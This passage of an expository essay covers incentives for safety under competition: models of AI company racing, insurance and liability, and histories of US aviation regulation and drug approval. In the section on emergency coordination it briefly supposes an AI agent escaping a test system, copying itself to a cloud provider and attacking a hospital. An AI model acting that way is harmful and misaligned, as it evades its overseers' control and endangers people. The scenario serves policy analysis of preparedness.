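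In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), dropping the winner-takes-all assumption weakens the race between AI companies but doesn't end it. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5 without deciding the outcome. Three companies divide their computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If a lead mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe without the limit would be 49%.

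Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a lead to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages themselves, although those comparisons also depend on the scenario.

The companies in Gan's model race because each wants a better chance of winning and counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if a lead brought no advantage, or 33% if companies still competed for the lead but each instead counted all of the danger from its own research. With both causes present, the chance would be 53% for two racing companies and 81% for four. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

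In this model, if one company alone slowed to the common limit, its two rivals would slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 57%. A company that promises to slow down therefore gives up its chance of leading for a modest gain in safety. This may be one reason AI companies have weakened some of their promises.

More safety research would not solve the problem either. If every company raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but the companies would use part of the improvement to go faster. If they also followed a common limit, the chance would be 4%.

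### Does safety always slow a company down?

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from a team's score. In Gan's model, a company that uses a chip for safety research can't use it for anything else. Real safety measures vary more in how they affect performance. Requiring a person to approve every action slows an agent each time it acts, but keeping a log hardly slows it and helps engineers find faults. Isolating an agent can even save time, because a customer can leave it to work alone if it can't damage anything important.

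In arguing that competition weakens safety, Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety adds less to a company's speed than the same money spent elsewhere, not that every safety measure slows the company down. This assumption is probably true of long tests before a release, but less likely to be true of measures customers require before buying an agent.

### When safer products sell better

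*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build products on a single supplier's model, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training makes such mistakes rarer, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take business from other agencies. Tsoy finds that these agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each gains partly at the others' expense.

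The supplier may spend too little on safety training because better training would help every agency, but the supplier can recover only part of that benefit through its fees. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises spending, although a very strict one could make the supplier leave the market.

Tsoy considers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more than their industry as a whole would like, but that may still be less than the public needs.

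The market rewards safety only if customers can judge it. Askell and colleagues point out that airline passengers cannot inspect aircraft software, and customers will find a complex AI model just as hard to inspect. Even its developer may overestimate how safe it is. Customers can wait to see which products fail, but somebody has to suffer those failures first. Visible failures and competition then work together, because an accident shows customers which product is unsafe and gives them a reason to buy from a rival. Economists have looked for this effect in airlines' profits after crashes.

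Many of the people an AI system harms are not its customers. Bengio and colleagues note that when someone uses AI to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers a harm that the developer does not. The victim can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription, and neither can a company when somebody else's agent breaks into its servers. Competition for customers can therefore lead developers to protect the buyer's own files well and everybody else poorly.

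Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not cut safety as far as they can to compete. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive for the company responsible. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI companies, partly because regulators lack information and the companies can move abroad.

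Courts and insurers could strengthen the competitive pressure toward safety without a new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can save money by documenting how it manages risk. It cites research on nuclear operators by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. An insurer that charges careful companies less gives them an advantage over careless ones, even if customers can't tell the two apart.

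Kierans and colleagues also describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lacked it too. That would remove one of the usual reasons to be only as careful as the least careful competitor. The argument is stronger for businesses that use agents than for model developers, since Rossini found that liability gaps are largest for developers.

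### Protections that benefit everyone

Customers, insurers and courts mainly reward a company for preventing its own failures. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' policies neglect how several organisations would respond together after prevention fails. If an agent escaped from a company's test system, copied itself to a cloud provider and attacked a hospital, the people involved would have to decide who should shut down what and who should warn other hospitals. Mengesha expects that, as things stand, they would be discussing this for the first time during the emergency.

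Companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because a company that pays for it bears the full cost but shares the benefits with everyone else. For example, a shared emergency system might cost $10 million a year and save each of ten companies $3 million. It would save $30 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. Each company would do best if another paid. Economists call such a system a public good. Demand for safer products doesn't solve the problem, because the system protects rivals' customers too, so the company that pays for it can't offer its own customers any extra safety.

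Mengesha gives other reasons why companies hold back. A company that publishes what it will do in an emergency has less freedom in later dealings with regulators and competitors. If it sets the threshold for action too low, false alarms will create pressure to relax it, and if it sets the threshold too high, the harm will grow before anyone acts. Someone also has to update the warning data every year, even when nothing happens.

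Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate change in which groups could prevent a catastrophe if their members contributed enough. When people didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted the group to succeed. AI companies similarly disagree about what level of risk is unacceptable and don't know how their rivals would respond to it.

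AI companies could share some of the costs of safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading companies collaborate on safety research, since competition may otherwise outweigh any profit from making AI safe. Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans covering what would prompt them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis.

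Mengesha suggests that a company could post a bond to discourage empty promises, and lose it if it failed to carry out its plan. The authority would have to know when the conditions for action had arisen, which would be difficult if the evidence was in the company's own logs.

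## Aviation from the 1926 Air Commerce Act to the 2025 Potomac collision

In the early 1920s, American aviation firms asked the federal government for safety measures that none of them could profitably provide alone. This counts against the view that safety rules come mainly from accidents. Later aviation laws followed accidents, but most of the proposals behind them predated those accidents.

### Airlines ask for regulation

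Before 1926, anyone in the United States could carry passengers without a federal licence or inspection. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs describes an airline industry with a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no proper network of airports and marked routes. An airline couldn't make travellers and insurers trust flying in general just by looking after its own aeroplanes.

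President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation today, he did so at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, set up airways and investigate accidents. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the department's first regulations also required licences for mechanics who repaired commercial aircraft, and anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

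Several earlier bills had failed, so the industry's wishes don't fully explain why Congress acted when it did. Downs thinks a 1925 law made some kind of regulation inevitable by paying private firms to carry airmail, which drew big investors into aviation. Accidents also contributed. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed in a storm, shortly after a Navy seaplane went missing on a flight to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. Coolidge had Mitchell court-martialled and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, partly to keep control of the debate. The board recommended a civil aviation bureau, and its members soon introduced bills in Congress.

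Licensing civil pilots would not have saved either Navy aircraft. The losses gave the president a reason to deal with aviation that autumn, but the rules came from people who wanted to run passenger and mail services.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, both airliners were in radio contact with the ground but had left the controlled airways to fly a more direct route, so their pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31 a.m. The controller did not warn the pilots, and the rules did not require it.

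Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called. The collision was a major cause, but the dates show how much was already under way:

- In 1955, the Harding Report warned that the need for better air traffic management had become critical.
- In February 1956, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan.
- In June 1956, the two airliners collided.
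- In May 1957, Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency.
- In August 1957, Eisenhower signed a law to modernise air traffic control.
- In August 1958, Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency.

Just before the collision, the House of Representatives also held extensive hearings on air traffic control and the introduction of passenger jets (FAA, 2022). That February, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a private safety group, had warned that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a collision between two large airliners.

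The collision brought public pressure and more money for air traffic control. But *Air Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, says it took several major accidents to make Congress act, and singles out two crashes between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958. Those crashes strengthened the case for putting military and civilian flights under one system of control. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* also credits the coming introduction of jet airliners, which would have required changes even without a collision.

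A collision at Arlington, near Washington, killed 55 people in 1949, and American aircraft were involved in 80 midair collisions from 1950 to 1955. None of these earlier accidents led to a new agency. Unlike any of the 80, the Grand Canyon collision involved two large airliners, and it killed more people than any previous aviation disaster.

Such accidents continued under the new agency. In December 1960, a United DC-8 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over New York, killing 134 people, including six on the ground. The FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation* notes that the overhaul begun after 1956 was still in progress. The DC-8 had flown past the point where it should have circled, and one of its navigation receivers was not working. The FAA then made pilots report such faults to controllers and limited aircraft speeds near airports. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*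 (Fiebig, 2019) credits much of aviation's later improvement to the practice, which took hold after this accident, of following a public investigation with compulsory rules.

### Near misses and the people who report them

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud when its crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits United with a new internal programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously. United told its own pilots about the near miss, NASA explains, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

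The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended a national reporting system, and the FAA started one in the spring of 1975, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, traces such schemes to the early 1940s and says they had disappointed mainly because people hesitated to describe their own mistakes to an authority that could punish them. Pilots had the same worry about the FAA, even though it promised not to use their reports against them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to take over, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

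Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude and descends 500 feet too low, but nothing happens. The pilot sends NASA a report on a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. Analysts may call with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it without keeping a copy, and remove anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA has agreed not to ask who sent the report, and its regulations forbid it from using the report to punish anyone.

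The FAA could still learn about the descent from radar. In that case it may find that the pilot broke a rule, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
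- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip provides the proof. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute. Reynard, who directed the programme, thinks the broader waiver would eventually have ended it, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. Nobody has weakened the promise of confidentiality, which Reynard considers essential.

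In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings, the NASA physician who helped found it, reported that the FAA and others had answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months and has received over 2.3 million in total. People evidently trust the system enough to use it, but the figures don't measure how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may reflect more trust rather than more danger.

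To learn from a near miss, airlines also have to recognise it as a warning. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model compares each airline with itself over time to test whether its accidents fell after earlier accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

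The difference matters because the second kind can have equally serious causes. If two aircraft almost collide, both crews know how close they came. But if pilots have coped with a faulty instrument ten times, the airline may conclude that they can keep doing so, when they may only have been lucky. Other changes that followed an obvious near miss, such as closer attention from regulators, could also explain the study's results. Still, the study supports the idea that visibility affects learning, even inside companies with detailed records.

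### Why investigators do not write the rules

The 1926 act had the Department of Commerce promote aviation, regulate it and investigate its accidents, so an investigator might have to report that the department's own rule or beacon had caused a crash. The 1958 act left investigations outside the new FAA. When Congress created the Department of Transportation in the 1960s, it attached the NTSB to that department, but it separated the two in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, since an accident may reveal faults in the government's own work.

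Because the NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't write rules, it can also recommend a remedy without negotiating its cost. The FAA, which writes the rules, has to consider what airlines can afford and how soon they can install new equipment. If one agency did both jobs, it might leave an expensive remedy out of its report to avoid a fight over the rule. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses the two agencies' roles as a model for handling AI incidents.

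The NTSB investigates accidents independently but can't force anyone to fix the faults it finds, and the FAA can decline to follow its advice. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but instead of issuing a binding order, the FAA let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, ask airlines to make modifications. McDonnell Douglas was then competing hard with Lockheed for the same customers. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

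### Profits, competition and accidents

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, used US crashes between 1960 and 1985 to test whether investors and passengers punish an airline that crashes. The airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, a mild penalty for a fatal crash. The researchers found little sign that passengers switched airlines before Congress removed most controls on fares and routes in 1978, and only weak evidence that they did afterwards. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that investors marked down an airline's shares after a crash only when the airline was at fault.

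Competition could even reduce safety by leaving airlines with less money for maintenance and training. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the profit margins of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accidents, allowing for other differences such as how much they flew. Lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents and incidents, especially at smaller airlines. This fits the idea that struggling airlines economise on safety, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of money causes accidents, because poor management could cause both.

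The 1978 reform was a larger test. Before then, a federal board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, and many people feared that open competition would make flying more dangerous. Alfred Kahn, the economist who had led the board and championed the reform, later reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45% below their averages in the six or twelve years before the reform, depending on the measure.

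Accidents were already becoming rarer before 1978 because of better engines, navigation and training, so competition doesn't explain the decline. But the figures count against the claim that more competition necessarily makes an industry less safe. The reform left the FAA's safety rules in place, so a new airline could undercut its rivals on price but could not legally skip an inspection. Rose's result is consistent with these figures, since airlines with low profits may have more accidents than others even as the whole industry becomes safer.

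Fiebig adds that the people who die in airline crashes are usually the airline's own customers, and that a government can punish a dangerous airline by refusing it permission to land. Both pressures affect aircraft manufacturers less directly, because their customers are airlines, which also want lower fuel and training costs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. This would bring a competing aircraft to market years sooner than developing a new one.

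The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push it back down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the nose's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated too steep an angle, MCAS would push the nose down when it shouldn't, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

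Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which takes time and costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. A US House committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes how this goal shaped the company's decisions. Boeing employees noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The FAA later agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By then Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on training did not know that.

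The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify the aircraft. Under a system called delegation, the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. Those employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In early October 2018, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

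Three weeks later, on 29 October, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both flights.

The first MAX crash was the kind that should attract attention, because it was sudden and deadly, involved a new aircraft, and was known around the world within hours. Yet the MAX kept flying for more than four months afterward.

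The crash seemed to have several causes. The sensor was a faulty replacement part, Lion Air's maintenance had been poor, and the crew had not followed the checklist that Boeing thought would save the aircraft. Each of these facts suggested a problem with one airline rather than with the design. The day before, MCAS had also activated on the same aircraft. That crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and completed the flight, but did not mention this step in its maintenance report. Someone could read the episode as evidence that pilots could handle the fault. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines don't learn from this kind of near miss.

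As a partial remedy, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and which checklist to use, while Boeing worked on the software. In December the FAA estimated that without a correction, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials judged that the instructions to pilots would keep the risk acceptable for the few months until the new software was ready. Grounding the aircraft would have stopped hundreds of flights a day and hurt Boeing while Airbus kept selling planes.

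The second crash made it much harder to blame one airline. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA did not ground the plane until 13 March, when satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. It kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing's competitive position did eventually suffer, but that risk had not been enough to prevent the shortcut.

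Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. The act still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but it gave the agency a say over which company employees act on its behalf and protected those employees from interference. It also made manufacturers disclose more about systems that can affect control of an aircraft.

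One of its provisions soon conflicted with Boeing's product plans. Any new model that the FAA certified after December 2022 had to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing still had two versions of the MAX awaiting certification, and neither had such a system. The company argued that pilots would be safer with the same cockpit in every version, and its chief executive suggested that Boeing might cancel the larger one. In December 2022, two years after passing the law, Congress left most of it in place but exempted both versions, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

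### Why aviation was slow to adopt AI

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found little sign that aviation companies were racing to adopt AI, although the MAX might suggest that aircraft makers will adopt any technology that gives them an advantage over a rival. The companies were interested in AI, but they were moving slowly wherever an error could cause a crash.

Certification was a large part of the reason. A manufacturer normally has to write down what flight software must do, link the code to those requirements and show by testing that it meets them. Engineers can do this with conventional software, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples, so nobody can trace each decision to a written requirement. Companies found it easier to use AI for jobs such as predicting when parts would need maintenance, where a person could check the result.

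The companies were therefore cautious partly because of rules that predate modern AI. A manufacturer lost little by waiting if its rivals faced the same rules. The rules were less effective against badly designed conventional software such as MCAS, which passed certification.

### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River in Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the first major crash of a US airliner in almost 16 years.

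Before the collision, the FAA had data showing a pattern of close calls near the airport but had not acted on it. The NTSB examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. At one point, the helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below the landing path to the runway the jet was approaching.

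A technical remedy, ADS-B In, was also available. It shows pilots the traffic around them by receiving the position broadcasts, called ADS-B Out, that most aircraft in busy airspace must transmit, but the FAA did not require it. The NTSB had repeatedly recommended such a requirement, and its investigators concluded that the equipment could have made the crews more aware of each other (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position. The armed forces had an exemption for sensitive missions, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says they had used it to fly near busy airports without transmitting.

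The FAA acted first. In March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, it followed urgent recommendations from the NTSB and closed the section of the helicopter route nearest the airport when aircraft were using certain runways. It could act that quickly because it could change its own routes without waiting for Congress or for airlines to buy anything.

Legislation took much longer. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In, in December 2025. The House rejected it, as CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports, and passed its own ALERT Act 396 to 10 in April 2026. According to AIN's *US House Overwhelmingly Approves Alert Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors designed it to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations from the accident. The bill became stricter before it passed. Earlier drafts left the equipment requirements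 to the FAA, but the final House version set a deadline of 31 December 2031, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

The two chambers then spent months reconciling their bills, mainly because of disagreements over military aircraft. Competition between airlines had little to do with the delay. A rule that applies to every aircraft in the same airspace gives no airline an advantage, and the hardest dispute was with the military, which does not compete for customers.

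Congressional leaders announced an agreement on an aviation safety bill on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision. Routine military flights, training flights and flights carrying other federal officials would lose their exemption from broadcasting, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide. Neither chamber had voted on the final text. Two days later, Focal News' *Congress Reaches Deal on Aviation Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the victims' families were pressing for a vote before Congress adjourned.

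## Medicine approval in the United States since 1937

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The company first has to show that the medicine is safe and that it works. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938 and the effectiveness requirement in 1962, each time after a drug had killed or injured many people. It was already considering a reform bill before each of these disasters. Since the 1980s, patients and drug companies have often pressed the FDA to approve medicines faster.

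### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. A 1906 law banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, so the FDA mostly acted after a product was on sale.

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, was already used safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze and destroys the kidneys. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. A simple animal test would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported it.

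The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association about several deaths. The association's laboratory identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, but it didn't say the product was deadly until the FDA insisted.

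Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could seize the product because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds.

### What the deaths changed in the 1938 law

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law. To show why it was needed, the FDA put together an exhibition of harmful and useless products that became known as the "Chamber of Horrors". One was Banbar, a weed extract that its maker sold to diabetics, who could die if they took it instead of insulin.

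The bill stalled because several groups objected to different parts of it. Makers of packaged medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep control of advertising, and in 1936 the House rejected a compromise on that point by 190 votes to 70. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on pesticide residue.

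In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the 1938 law to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a shocking event causes a public outcry that makes politicians regulate. The dates fit this narrative, since the deaths came in the autumn of 1937 and President Roosevelt signed the law the following June.

Evidence of a public outcry is harder to find. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first version of the bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a few months after the law passed, that the public knew little or nothing about the bill. In five years the New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers also thought there had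 seldom been reason to doubt that Congress would pass some new law.

The deaths had a clearer effect on the law's content. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because those bills would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but would not have made a company prove a drug safe before selling it. Copeland now proposed that requirement, and the Senate passed it without debate. It took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the law, while most other provisions took effect a year later. The disaster didn't end the disputes over other parts of the law. The apple growers kept fighting over pesticide limits until the last weeks and won part of what they wanted.

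The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA, that officials also helped turn the deaths into a reason for reform. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, the poisonings received little news coverage until a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. The review also says the FDA wanted the power to approve drugs even before 1937. Cavers, however, recalls that the drafters kept to the existing system of policing products after sale and considered licensing politically impracticable. Both accounts could be true if FDA officials wanted the power but did not expect Congress to grant it.

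Other drugs had harmed people without leading to a law. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol was still causing blindness and death years after it went on sale, and that cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy, had caused fatal liver damage. Sulfanilamide killed many people within weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one product.

Competition produced little support for the bill, even from careful companies. Cavers thought firms with high standards would gain from stricter rules, but not enough to outweigh their fear of new burdens. Opponents of the bill tried to get a weak law that the public would accept rather than defeat it entirely, because consumers might have concluded from a defeat that the industry had something to hide.

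### Thalidomide

Under the 1938 law, a company sent the FDA evidence that its drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period to up to 180 days. The FDA could not refuse a drug just because it didn't work.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and asked for more. Each time the FDA declared the application incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. Kelsey then read a report in a British medical journal that long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and asked for evidence that the drug would not harm a foetus. The company pressed for a decision, but Kelsey did not approve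 the drug.

In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred because Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely regulated.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the usual account of the FDA's success, pointing out that the agency learned about the birth defects when the public did and that the company withdrew its own application. Kelsey had not discovered the defects, but her refusal to accept weak evidence kept the drug off the American market during the 14 months before anyone did. A rule that makes the seller prove safety can prevent an accident even if the regulator doesn't know what the danger is.

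For the United States, thalidomide was largely a near miss, but the injured children in Europe showed Americans what Kelsey had prevented.

### From high prices to proof that a drug works

Senator Estes Kefauver, who ran a subcommittee on monopolies, had begun hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, before anyone had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. He was mainly concerned about prices. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) summarises the complaint that a company could make a small change to an existing drug, patent the result and advertise it to doctors with exaggerated claims. Doctors had less reason to question those claims because they did not pay for the medicine, so according to this complaint, patients paid high prices for drugs no better than the old ones. A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee that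 drug companies, unlike other industries, sold many of their failures as well as their successes.

Kefauver wanted to weaken drug patents and to make companies prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. His staff then gave the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to Morton Mintz, a reporter at the Washington Post, whose article in July made Kelsey a national heroine. Carpenter describes the article as a leak that Kefauver's allies timed to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October.

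Under the 1962 law, a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA's time to review it had run out. The FDA had to approve each one. The law also gave the FDA control over trials on people, which would have limited the distribution of thalidomide to American doctors. But its best-known provision, that a company must prove its drug effective, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. Kefauver's allies used a safety scare to pass a remedy for a different problem. The final law left out the patent proposals, which the industry had opposed most strongly.

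Peltzman doubts that the law would have passed without thalidomide. The law is therefore a good example of a visible failure leading to a rule, although the rule itself came from an argument about value for money.

### Did the 1962 law do more harm than good?

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman, an economist, tried to work out how much of the fall was due to the law. This meant estimating how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, using an equation fitted to the years 1948 to 1962:

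n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures how many prescriptions Americans were buying about two years earlier, P measures their spending on doctors at that time, and N is the number of drugs that companies had already introduced since 1945. A growing market raises n, and a large existing stock of drugs lowers it. The estimate for k was 0.67, so each year companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between the number of drugs they wanted available and the number they already had.

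The equation explained 80% of the variation before 1962. For the years after the law, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

That conclusion depends heavily on an equation fitted to only 15 years. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the equation treats this decline as temporary. A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some independent support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. If chemists everywhere had been running out of easy discoveries, Britain should have seen a similar fall.

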